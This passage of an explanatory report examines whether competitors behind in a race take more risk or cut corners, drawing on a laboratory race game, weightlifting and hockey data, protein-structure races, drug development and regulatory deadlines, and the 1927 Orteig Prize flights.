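The payoffs suggest why the higher risk made so little difference. The race lasted nine rounds on average. If each player had to use the same method throughout, average earnings would be:

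| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. At both 60% and 90%, a player does best by choosing the same method as the rival, so two players who trust each other to be safe can earn 59 each, but a player who expects an unsafe rival should be unsafe too. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% makes an unsafe race much worse for both players but doesn't change their best replies.

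Players could switch methods between rounds. At 90%, for example, someone whose rival always played unsafe could play safe once and unsafe after that. That player would lose by half a step but keep average earnings of 16.6, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. In a real race, however, a company that cuts corners can have an accident even if it loses.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who started with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

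The evidence that being behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had made the safe choice in the previous round, each step of a lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis ignores the player's first choice. If a player had just made an unsafe choice while the rival made a safe one, the same estimates imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice. The researchers warn against reading their results as cause and effect, because every choice depends on everything both players did before.

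The experiment also can't show whether people take more risk near the finish. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected number of remaining rounds stayed the same, as in the memoryless models.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game. Some models made unsafe choices about equally often but responded quite differently to being ahead or behind. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the score, and relabeling the choices could change how a model played. The results therefore can't substitute for evidence about people or companies.

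### Weightlifters who announce their risks

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer risk from results, which also depend on skill and luck. Weightlifting avoids this problem because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight counts for more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements to compare how much risk lifters took at different interim ranks.

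The data cover 3,763 lifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the final score is the sum of the best successful lift of each type. Because rankings change a lot during a competition, the researchers could compare the same lifter at different ranks on the same day.

Lifters took the least risk when they were first and the most when they were sixth. Moving from first to sixth raised the announced weight by at least 1.8 kg in the researchers' preferred estimates, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. In simpler estimates, the difference was 0.7 to 0.9 kg. Below sixth place, lifters took less risk the lower they ranked, and from about 17th place they took no more than the leader.

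The size of the prizes helps to explain this pattern. Between neighboring positions, risk rose most from first to second and from third to fourth. A leader cannot gain a place, while a lifter in fourth is one place short of a medal. Someone in 20th has little chance of a medal even with a very ambitious lift. Risk-taking therefore depends on having a better prize within reach as well as on being behind.

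The distance to the nearest rivals mattered too. Lifters announced about 1.2 kg more than usual when the competitor above was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the one above was far away and the one below was close. Lifters also took more risk when many competitors had similar scores, which fits the models in which a close race encourages both sides to gamble.

At the same announced weight, a lifter was also at least 10% more likely to succeed from sixth place than from first. Being in a close contest reduced the chance of success by about 14%. Genakos and Pagliero ruled out tiredness and weaker incentives as the main causes, and think the cause is probably psychological pressure. They found similar results in competitive diving. A late rise in failures therefore doesn't prove that competitors have chosen to take more risk, because leaders near the finish may perform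 worse under pressure.

The announcements don't show whether risk-taking rises near the end, because the main analysis combines several stages of the competition. In the second type of lift, the success rate falls from 81% on first attempts to 56% on second attempts and 32% on third attempts. But lifters would have good reason to attempt heavier weights later even without a rival, because a failed last attempt doesn't cancel an earlier success. The rules also prevent lifters from lowering the weight and force them to add at least 1 kg after a success.

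Nishihata and Otani (2024) separated the effect of rivals from this general rise in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*. They studied 246,521 performances in bench-press competitions, in which each lifter has three attempts. For each rival, they measured how far the rival's next weight exceeded the lifter's best so far. Lifters can't yet see the next weight of the rival above them, so the researchers used a predicted value.

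| Effect of a rival | Second attempt | Third attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight added for each extra kg expected from the rival above | 0.45 kg | 0.41 kg |
| Weight added for each extra kg declared by the rival below | 0.11 kg | 0.06 kg |
| Change in success rate when the lift could overtake the rival above | −0.5 points (not significant) | −3.4 points |
| Change in success rate when the rival below has moved ahead | +1.3 points | +3.2 points |

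Rivals led lifters to attempt heavier weights, but the effect was no larger on the last attempt than on the one before, and if anything slightly smaller. Pressure affected performance more on the last attempt, when lifters did worse if they were trying to overtake someone and better if they were trying to win back a place. The competitors were amateurs with no prize money at stake, so a large prize could produce a different response. Still, this is one of the few studies that measure chosen risk at two distances from the finish.

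### Removing the goalkeeper

Ice hockey has a much more obvious late gamble. A team that is behind can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes both teams more likely to score. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid 'Sudden Death' Situations* traces the move to a 1931 National Hockey League (NHL) game, when the Boston Bruins were losing 1–0 with a minute left. It failed, but Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) found that teams now use it almost universally when behind late in a game.

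The league explains in *Pulling the Goaltender* that a tying goal earns a point in the standings, while a team that is already losing gives up nothing by conceding again. An example with invented scoring rates shows why this argument gets stronger as time runs out. Suppose a team is one goal behind, and each side normally scores 0.04 goals a minute. Without its goalkeeper, the team scores 0.12 goals a minute and concedes 0.26. For simplicity, assume that conceding another goal would settle the game.

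Let V be the team's chance of tying the game from its current position. Removing the goalkeeper adds 0.08 goals a minute to its scoring rate, and each goal is worth 1 − V. It also adds 0.22 to the rate at which it concedes, which costs V each time. The team should therefore remove its goalkeeper when

0.08(1 − V) > 0.22V, which means V < 0.27.

With plenty of time left, the team has a good chance of tying the game with its goalkeeper in place, so it has something to lose. That chance shrinks as the clock runs down, and V falls to 0.27 with 4.9 minutes left. Removing the goalkeeper then gives the team a 27% chance of tying, compared with 21% if it waits until the last minute and 16% if it never removes the goalkeeper.

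In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) made a more detailed calculation. They divided the game into 10-second intervals and estimated scoring chances from the 2015–16 NHL season, according to *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*. They concluded that a team one goal behind should remove its goalkeeper with about six minutes left, and that a team further behind should do so earlier. At the time, teams usually waited until fewer than two minutes were left, and often until the last minute, according to a New York University notice on Newswise.

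Teams therefore gambled later than they should have. They were too cautious for four minutes and gambled only in the last two, which an observer might wrongly take as a sign that the deadline had made them reckless. A research team that tries something desperate just before a deadline may similarly have put off a gamble that would have made more sense earlier.

NHL teams have since started removing their goalkeepers earlier, as The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* reported in 2022. Jared Bednar, the Colorado Avalanche's coach, gave some of the credit to his predecessor Patrick Roy, who was willing to remove his goalkeeper with a lot of time left. So the timing of late risks like this one can change as competitors learn, even when the rules and the prize stay much the same.

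Professional teams do not always gamble when they fall behind. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* tested whether professional teams trailing after the first stage of a two-stage contest take more risk in the second because they have nothing to lose. It found no support for this, even though the incentives were clear. Hockey may be unusual in that a trailing team has a simple, well-understood gamble it can take at any moment.

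### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual funds pool investors' money and compete for more of it partly by outperforming other funds. If investors compare annual results, a manager who is behind in June has six months to catch up and may buy riskier assets to do so. Genakos and Pagliero cite two well-known studies, by Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and by Chevalier and Ellison (1997), which both found that funds with relatively poor results by mid-year had more volatile returns afterwards.

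Jeffrey Busse disputed the finding in 2001. When he used daily returns instead of monthly ones, funds that were behind no longer showed an unusual increase in volatility. He attributed the earlier result to a bias in estimates based on monthly returns. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, so these estimates are also rough.

Even a reliable increase in a fund's volatility would be harder to interpret than a lifter's announcement, because the fund's existing investments can become more volatile without the manager choosing to take more risk. The mutual-fund evidence is therefore a weak basis for claiming that followers gamble before a deadline. Hockey is a clearer example because anyone can see when the goalkeeper leaves the ice.

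### How far the comparison with research goes

Genakos himself draws the comparison with research. An article for the World Economic Forum (2017) suggests that a drug company behind in a patent race may turn to riskier projects, much as a fund manager with poor returns may buy riskier assets. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The ‘choke factor’* (2017) says that weightlifting, fund management and drug development reward people in a similar way. The prizes are set beforehand, most of their value goes to the top few, and competitors win them by beating others rather than by reaching a given standard.

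However, a hockey team with a lead can't end the game early, whereas the leader in a research race usually ends the contest by finishing. The follower therefore has to guess how much time it has left. It may put off a gamble until too late if it thinks the leader is far from finishing, or gamble long before it needs to if it fears the leader is about to finish.

Competitors in sport also know the score and see the result of each attempt at once. In research, a firm may not know whether it is ahead, and it may wait years to learn whether its own gamble worked. The leaderboard experiment suggests that knowing the score affects behavior, since students drew more often when they couldn't see who was winning. It is also harder to change methods late in a research race than late in a game. A hockey coach can send on an extra attacker in seconds, but a drug company that begins a new program a month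 before its rival files for a patent can't expect to catch up.

The biggest difference is the opportunity to cut corners. In a bench-press competition, three referees judge each lift, and it counts only if at least two approve it. A lifter can choose a weight that is too heavy but can't win with a lift that only looks complete. A firm can sometimes win by releasing a product whose defects appear after it has collected the prize. Of the studies described here, only the experiments with safe and unsafe development include anything like this choice, and even there the player who cuts corners bears the whole loss from a setback.

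## Statistical evidence from protein research and drug development

Corner-cutting is hard to measure in research because few projects are alike and nobody grades the results on a common scale. Research on protein shapes is an exception. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and knowing that shape helps scientists understand what the protein does and design drugs that act on it. Most teams work out the shape by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They then deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, which checks every X-ray model with the same software.

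Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to test whether fear of losing a race makes scientists release work too soon. They start from the trade-off that Bobtcheff and colleagues describe, between improving a project and publishing it before a rival does, and add that important projects attract more rivals. If so, scientists should rush their work most on the most important proteins, and their models of those proteins should be the worst.

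### Do scientists rush the most important proteins?

Hill and Stein judged a protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the paper describing its structure. They used only facts a team could know before starting, such as the type of protein, the species it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the protein's potential. It is a rough guide, since it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in papers' citation ranks.

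They measured quality with three of the archive's checks: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data the team set aside while building it, and how often the protein chain bends at implausible angles. They measured speed by the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the model. This measure leaves out the time a team spends growing crystals, which can be the longest part of the work.

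Competition was harder to measure. The archive keeps a deposit secret until the team publishes its paper, or for a year if it doesn't publish one. Hill and Stein therefore count two teams as racing if they were working on nearly identical proteins and the loser had already deposited its model when the winner's became public. About 8% of the models from ordinary laboratories met this definition.

Hill and Stein's study covers 20,434 proteins that nobody had deposited before. Ordinary laboratories in universities and companies solved 16,215 of them. The study compares high-potential proteins (at the 90th percentile of potential) with low-potential ones (at the 10th). High-potential proteins had about a 10% chance of being in a race, against 6% for low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took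 1.8 years. The models of high-potential proteins were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A standard deviation measures how much quality typically varies from one model to another.

When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, the difference in quality shrank by only about 10%. Large proteins are usually harder to study, so this suggests that the difference isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to study. The difference also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose important proteins. In that comparison, though, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

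A better test comes from structural genomics groups, whose scientists receive public money to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for ordinary laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about coming first. If important proteins were harder but competition made no difference, both kinds of team should do worse on them to the same extent. Hill and Stein's estimates give the following differences between high-potential and low-potential proteins:

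| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Gap between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The structural genomics groups spent more time on important proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less. Model quality fell with importance in both, but by much more in ordinary laboratories. The smaller fall in the structural genomics groups may mean that important proteins are somewhat harder, or that these groups care a little about coming first. Hill and Stein therefore treat the gap of 0.4 standard deviations as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. On the least important proteins, the two kinds of team produced models of similar quality.

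### Real rivals and imagined ones

The evidence is weaker for the races that actually took place. Ordinary laboratories finished their protein models about five months sooner if they turned out to be in a race, but the models were only slightly lower in quality, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor measure of how much competition scientists fear, because a scientist may rush to beat a rival who doesn't exist or be unaware of a real one. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because they are more useful in medicine, and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. This extra competition was associated with about two months' less work and quality that was 0.2 standard deviations lower.

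That is a large effect for such a small rise in the chance of a race. It is plausible only if scientists' fear of rivals rises much more than the number of races. The method also assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. Hill and Stein checked the most obvious alternative, that human proteins are more complex, and found that they are, if anything, slightly simpler.

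A survey supports the idea that scientists expect far more competition than they face. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists about a hypothetical project. Those told it would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72% on average, compared with 57% among those told it would probably appear in a mid-ranked one. Both figures are far above the share of proteins in measured races, although that measure misses rivals who drop out early.

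The survey also randomly varied the threat of a rival. Scientists who were fairly confident they had no rival said they would spend 17 months finishing the project, compared with 11 months for those who thought they almost certainly had one. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. Its score for quality control was 3.4% lower overall, and 5% to 10% lower for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, so these answers could understate the effect.

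Hill and Stein sent the same questions to researchers in other fields and received 8,237 replies. In every field, researchers said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in almost every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biologists stood out mainly because they expected much more competition for important projects.

### What the haste costs

A poor model can still show roughly what a protein does, but designing a drug usually requires a more precise one. About 35% of models from ordinary laboratories don't meet a common standard of detail for drug design.

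Other scientists often improve these models later, but they usually have to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could produce a good model in a year but rushes out a worse one in six months. A second biologist then needs a year to produce the good model, so the two biologists spend 18 months on work that should have taken 12.

Later deposits closed about three quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. On average, it took 3.1 years for a better model of the same protein to appear. The main lasting cost is therefore the repeated work. Its size depends on which repeats count and how much each one costs:

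| Repeats included | Number | Total at $80,000 each | Total at $120,000 each | Total at $160,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All repeats | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Only those with some improvement in quality | 20,420 | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Only those with an improvement on every measure | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |

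Hill and Stein's estimates therefore range from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, with $120,000 as their preferred cost per structure. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The lower figures are more convincing estimates of the cost of haste, because the higher ones include thousands of repeats that did not improve on the original. Even some of the improvements might have happened anyway, as equipment got better. But none of the figures includes the cost of waiting years for a usable model.

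### Losing a race costs less than scientists think

How much scientists should rush depends on how much they would lose by being "scooped", which means that a rival publishes the same discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this loss in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races from the same archive.

The losing teams had already finished their models, so Hill and Stein could compare two completed projects on the same protein. The loser was almost as likely as the winner to publish a paper, but nearly 20% less likely to publish it in a top-ten journal. Its paper received 21% fewer citations. The loser therefore got about 44% of the two papers' citations, whereas in a winner-take-all race it would have got none.

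Most of the loss came from journals' preference for new results. Among papers in the same journal, losing reduced citations by only about 4%. Losing did more lasting harm to beginners, whose later work received 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% for experienced scientists. Winning teams were slightly more likely to come from top universities, but Hill and Stein found that adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results.

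Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they thought would happen:

| | What scientists expected | What the archive shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a rival publishes first after they submit their paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows shows roughly how much these mistakes matter. Scientists' answers imply an expected loss of about 16% of their citations, while the archive data imply less than 1%. The consolation prize in structural biology is large, but if scientists underestimate it, they will be less patient than they should be.

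The consolation prize also shrinks the longer the losing team takes to publish. In an earlier version of the study, Hill and Stein (2023) found no loss of citations when the second paper appeared within a month of the first, but a loss of about 50% when it appeared around eight months later. A team that has just lost but is nearly finished therefore has a reason to hurry.

Teams that lost the race before finishing their models took 1.4 years longer to get from X-ray data to a deposit than teams that lost after depositing. They also generally added more structures to their papers and wrote more about what the protein does, which made up for some of the credit they had lost. Part of the difference in time arises because slow teams are more likely to lose before they finish. But these teams could also no longer finish first, so they were free to take on a bigger project.

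### Does the haste increase near the finish?

The protein studies provide good evidence that the threat of a rival makes scientists hurry, and reasonably good evidence that this lowers quality. They provide much less evidence about the effect of nearing the prize. In the model in *Race to the Bottom*, each scientist assumes that a rival is as likely to have started before her as after her. She never learns whether she is early or late in the race, so her planned stopping point doesn't depend on the date.

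The data are similarly limited because they measure speed only in the last stage of the work, after a team has its X-ray data, and include a race only if both teams reach the end. They show that scientists hurry in the last stage when they fear a rival, but not that they hurry more than they did while growing crystals, when the same fear could have led them to accept a poor crystal.

Hill and Stein recount that in the field's early days, once a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, other scientists usually left it to complete the last stage without competition. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Comparing the two periods might show how much a rival matters close to the finish, but better equipment and new publishing rules would make the comparison hard to interpret.

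### When a rival's drug fails

Drug development makes it easier to see how close a project is to the end, because every drug has to pass through the same stages. Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe in a small number of people, Phase 2 trials test doses and whether the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it in a much larger group of patients. The firm then asks a regulator to approve the drug, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Between 2011 and 2020, 52% of the drugs in Phase 1 passed it, as did 29% of those in Phase 2, 58% of those in Phase 3 and 91% of those in the final review. At these rates, about 8% of drugs that start Phase 1 get through all four stages.

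If rivalry were the main influence on drug firms, a firm should become keener on a project when a competing one fails. Krieger tested this in *Trials and Terminations* (2021), using projects in clinical trials between 1997 and 2014. He checked whether firms abandoned their Phase 2 drugs after another firm's drug failed, and separated rivals aiming at the same disease from those using the same technology.

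| Failed drug | Change in the rate at which firms abandoned their own project |
| --- | --- |
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

When a competitor's drug failed, firms responded mainly to what they learned about their own drug. Losing a competitor made them more likely to continue only if they had few competitors to begin with and the failed drug used a different technology.

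An invented example shows how bad news can outweigh the loss of a rival. Suppose two firms are testing similar drugs for the same disease, and there is a 50% chance that the approach behind both is sound. If it is, each drug has a 60% chance of working, and if it isn't, both will fail, so each firm has a 30% chance of success. Success is worth 100 if the rival is still competing and 150 if it isn't, and completing the trials costs 28. At first, the project is worth 30 on average, which is more than the trials cost, so each firm continues.

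If the rival's drug fails, the chance that the approach is sound falls to 29%, and the firm's chance of success falls to 17%. Even with a prize of 150, the project is worth only 26, so the firm should stop. If the failed drug had used an unrelated approach, the firm's chance of success would still be 30% and its project would be worth 45.

Firms with drugs in the final stage of trials reacted less to every kind of news about competitors. The example suggests that this is because they have better evidence of their own. If a firm's own trials have already made it 90% confident in the approach, a rival's failure lowers its chance of success only from 54% to 47%, and the bigger prize more than makes up for this. But Krieger's result is about whether firms continue, not how quickly or carefully they do so. A firm in Phase 3 could ignore a rival's failure and still rush to beat a rival that was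 succeeding.

Krieger estimates that if firms had not learned from each other's failures, they would have spent another 1,683 quarters of a year on Phase 2 trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Rivalry between similar projects can therefore save money, as long as firms hear about these failures.

### When a firm's own drug fails

A loss can also make a firm rush, even if no rival has moved. A Phase 3 failure is among the worst setbacks in the industry because it comes after years of work and leaves a gap in the firm's plans for new products. The firm can fill that gap by licensing a drug, which means buying the right to develop and sell it, often from a small biotechnology company.

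Licensing a drug usually takes most of a year or longer. The buyer searches through many candidates, checks the science and patents, and negotiates a contract that keeps the seller's scientists involved. Hermosilla (2021) found in *Rushed Innovation* that large drug firms licensed more drugs within a year of a Phase 3 failure, and that these drugs were less likely to reach the market than those licensed at other times.

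In a summary for the magazine *Clinical Researcher*, Hermosilla (2020) reports on 20 of the world's largest drug firms, which had about 400 Phase 3 failures between 2000 and 2015. Licensing roughly doubled in the year after a failure, and drugs that firms licensed in that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market.

Pfizer's experience was one of the cases that prompted the research in *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (Hermosilla, 2018). After the company's heart drug torcetrapib failed in Phase 3, its chief executive promised to put more emphasis on licensing. Five months later, Pfizer announced a deal for another heart disease drug.

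The evidence that failures lead to more licensing is fairly strong, because the exact timing of a failure depends on things like how quickly a trial recruits patients. It is harder to show that haste made the licensed drugs do worse, because a firm that needs a replacement may also choose from a different set of drugs, or have less money and attention for them afterwards. Hermosilla's 2018 paper compared firms in similar circumstances and still found worse results, but with smaller effects on licensing (an increase of almost 50%) and only among some firms. Larger firms were more likely to react to a failure, and the firms that reacted most were also more likely to get worse results from doing so.

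Hermosilla thinks firms may have checked the drugs less carefully or agreed to contracts that left issues unresolved, which later caused disputes with the sellers. This would be corner-cutting in dealmaking rather than in research. It would also occur far from the end of the race, because most drugs are unproven when firms license them and the buyer is usually still years from having a product to sell.

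Hermosilla found that firms licensing in a hurry after losing a drug had a higher chance of failure, without evidence of bigger successes to make up for it. Such a firm resembles a follower in a race, but its hurried licensing looks more like a mistake than the sensible gamble a follower might take.

Failure doesn't necessarily make firms worse at developing drugs in the long run. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) found that experience of late-stage failures improved firms' later results, although experience of success helped more. The two findings are compatible if firms make poor decisions in the first few months after a failure but learn from it over several years.

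### When managers and regulators work to a deadline

Some drug firms put their staff under time pressure by setting annual targets. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, studied schemes that pay managers partly for meeting research goals, often measured by how many drugs advance to the next stage of trials. The share of firms in their sample with such schemes rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020.

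Managers on these schemes can gain by moving a weak drug forward. Most drugs fail in Phase 2, so one more failure is unlikely to damage a manager's reputation, whereas stopping the drug could cost the manager a bonus. According to an industry analysis cited by Da Rin and his co-authors, colleagues may even praise a team for its perseverance after a weak project fails.

To measure the effect, they compared drugs that firms had developed themselves with drugs licensed by similar firms. Firms examine a drug closely before licensing it, and often owe the seller a further payment when it moves to the next stage, so managers have less freedom to push a weak one forward. In Phase 2, paying managers for progress reduced the success rate of firms' own drugs compared with licensed ones. In Phase 1 and Phase 3, it made no difference or helped.

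The weak point was therefore the middle of the process rather than the end. Da Rin and colleagues attribute this to managers knowing things their superiors don't. A team preparing for Phase 2 may privately doubt that its drug works, while everyone else still has little evidence either way. By Phase 3, the results of earlier trials make it harder to hide a weak drug.

Licensed drugs succeeded more often partly because firms chose promising ones and found it harder to cancel them for business reasons. But firms that paid for progress did not choose noticeably better drugs to license than other firms did. The difference in Phase 2 also remained when the researchers excluded projects that firms stopped for non-technical reasons.

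A firm's success rate can fall even when its money is well spent. If a firm with ten drugs that each have a 29% chance of passing Phase 2 adds five with a 10% chance, its success rate falls to 23%, but its expected number of successes rises from 2.9 to 3.4. Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on their cost. Da Rin and colleagues conclude that the schemes make research less efficient, partly because they encourage firms to develop weak drugs of their own instead of licensing better ones.

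Regulators also face deadlines, even though they aren't competing for a prize. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has set target dates for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before these deadlines were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings.

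FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by the result, and a 2012 study by him and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline with later safety problems. However, complicated applications take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided when the deadline approaches. The drugs in those applications might cause more problems even if the reviewers never rushed.

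Calendar dates are a useful comparison because they are unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially if they had been reviewed unusually fast.

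Cohen and his co-authors think that regulators are trying to finish pending applications before holidays. The drugs may instead differ in some other way, since companies choose when to apply and regulators choose which applications to finish before a holiday. Competition between regulators is an unlikely explanation, because a regulator has no rival who could take the approval first. If haste is the cause, an approaching date can produce it without competition.

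Firms racing each other often have deadlines of their own. When a company skips tests in December, its managers may fear a competitor or may want to meet an annual target. Removing the competitor would help only in the first case. Evidence about rivals, such as Hill and Stein's survey, is therefore more useful for judging the effect of competition than a general rise in mistakes before a deadline.

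### Careless about testing but cautious about science

In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022) found evidence that drug firms are averse to risk, even though they rush. They measured a drug's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of earlier drugs. Novel drugs were less likely to win approval, but the patents behind them were more valuable, so firms had to choose between a safer project and one with a bigger possible reward.

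Drug firms appeared to choose too many safe projects. When Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, began to cover prescription drugs, firms whose existing products benefited became richer and responded by developing more novel drugs. The extra money did not make novel drugs any more likely to work. The researchers conclude that even large firms had previously avoided promising but risky drugs, because a failure would leave them short of money and raising more from investors is expensive.

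Rivals can make firms somewhat bolder. Krieger's study of failed trials suggests that firms are more willing to test drugs that will probably fail when several competitors are using the same technology. A firm may learn from a competitor's result that it should stop early, so it risks less money. This reason for taking risks differs from the follower's need to catch up, and it applies most before a firm has spent much on its own trials.

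A firm that avoids novel science can still cut corners. After a Phase 3 failure, it might look for a drug that closely resembles an existing one, to avoid another scientific gamble, and then sign the contract before its own experts have finished checking the data. Someone who judged the firm only by the novelty of its drugs would call it cautious and miss the possibly reckless deal.

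## Case histories from aviation and spaceflight

The studies of proteins and drugs measure the average effect of haste, but they rarely show how fear of a rival changed a particular decision. Official inquiries sometimes do, because investigators can read internal memos, question managers and work out who knew what at the time.

Hardly anyone holds an inquiry when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that 80 out of 100 aircraft programs are under schedule pressure, and that 5% of programs end in a fatal crash whether or not they are under pressure. Investigators will study five crashes and find schedule pressure in about four of them, even though it had no effect. To discover that, they would also have to count the 76 programs under pressure that ended safely.

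We therefore can't use case histories to estimate how often races end in accidents, but we can check whether the timing of the risks fits the theory. For each case, we can ask whether a rival was close, whether the finish was near, whether competitors took more risk than they had earlier in the same program, and what else could explain the risks they took.

### The Orteig Prize

In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a French-born hotel owner in New York, offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Nobody tried for it in the five years his offer was open, so he renewed it in 1925. Brady (2002), in *The Orteig Prize*, lists the main competitors:

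| Date | Crew | Engines | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 21, 1926 | René Fonck and three others | 3 | Crashed on takeoff for Paris; two died |
| April 16, 1927 | Richard Byrd and others | 3 | Turned over when landing from a first test flight; three injured |
| April 24, 1927 | Clarence Chamberlin and others | 1 | Minor damage to the landing gear |
| April 26, 1927 | Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster | 3 | Crashed on a test flight; both died |
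| May 8, 1927 | Charles Nungesser and François Coli | 1 | Disappeared after leaving Paris |
| May 20, 1927 | Charles Lindbergh | 1 | Reached Paris |

The clearest case of corner-cutting was also the earliest, Fonck's attempt. Igor Sikorsky, who built the plane, wanted more tests, but his company had run out of money and depended on advertising deals, and the flight's sponsors wanted to leave before the good weather ended. The plane had never flown at more than 20,000 pounds. It weighed over 28,000 on the day of the attempt, with four people aboard and a cabin that a decorator had fitted with leather panels and a sofa bed. It ran off the end of the runway and burned. Brady records no other attempt until the following April, so the hurry seems to have come more from the season and the sponsors than from a rival about to take off.

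By the spring of 1927 there were several rivals. The factory built Davis's plane in under six weeks, a company record. When it first flew, on April 9, Davis expected to spend between a month and six weeks on tests. According to Flight Safety Australia, he and Wooster died a week before their planned attempt, which means they intended to leave less than four weeks after the first flight. Davis had Fonck's crash in mind and increased the load with each test. But the last test raised the fuel load from 5,000 pounds to 9,000, in a plane already 1,130 pounds heavier than he wanted.

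Nungesser tested his plane for 22 days but never with a full load. He thought a fully loaded takeoff was so dangerous that he should do it only once. This is reasonable if a test is about as dangerous as the real flight and unlikely to lead to a fix, so a skipped test isn't always a sign of haste.

Other competitors were slower to leave. Byrd hadn't entered for the prize, and his backer insisted on more tests. Like the structural genomics groups in protein research, he had less reason to worry about coming first. He took off at the end of June, couldn't land at Paris because of fog, and came down off the French coast. No one was killed. Chamberlin's plane was the best tested of all. It had flown for 51 hours in April, long enough to reach Paris, but its owner, Charles Levine, quarreled with the crew, and one of the pilots got a court order that stopped the plane from leaving. Levine had also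 refused to start on Friday the 13th.

Lindbergh's main concern was weight. He flew alone, with one engine and no radio, and trimmed the edges off his maps. Donald Hall, who designed the plane, writes in *Technical Preparation of the Airplane "Spirit of St. Louis"* (1927) that he lengthened the wings of an existing mail plane by 10 feet, strengthened the structure and widened the landing gear, partly for safety, but kept the tail surfaces almost unchanged. The work took 60 days instead of the agreed 90, according to Flying Over Time (2002), a website about Hall.

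Lindbergh thought excess weight was more dangerous than flying alone with one engine, and the crashes of two overloaded three-engine planes support him. His plan looks like the gamble of a follower with less money than his rivals, but it may have been the safer choice. He had been trying to buy a single-engine plane since late 1926, so the approaching finish was not his reason for choosing one.

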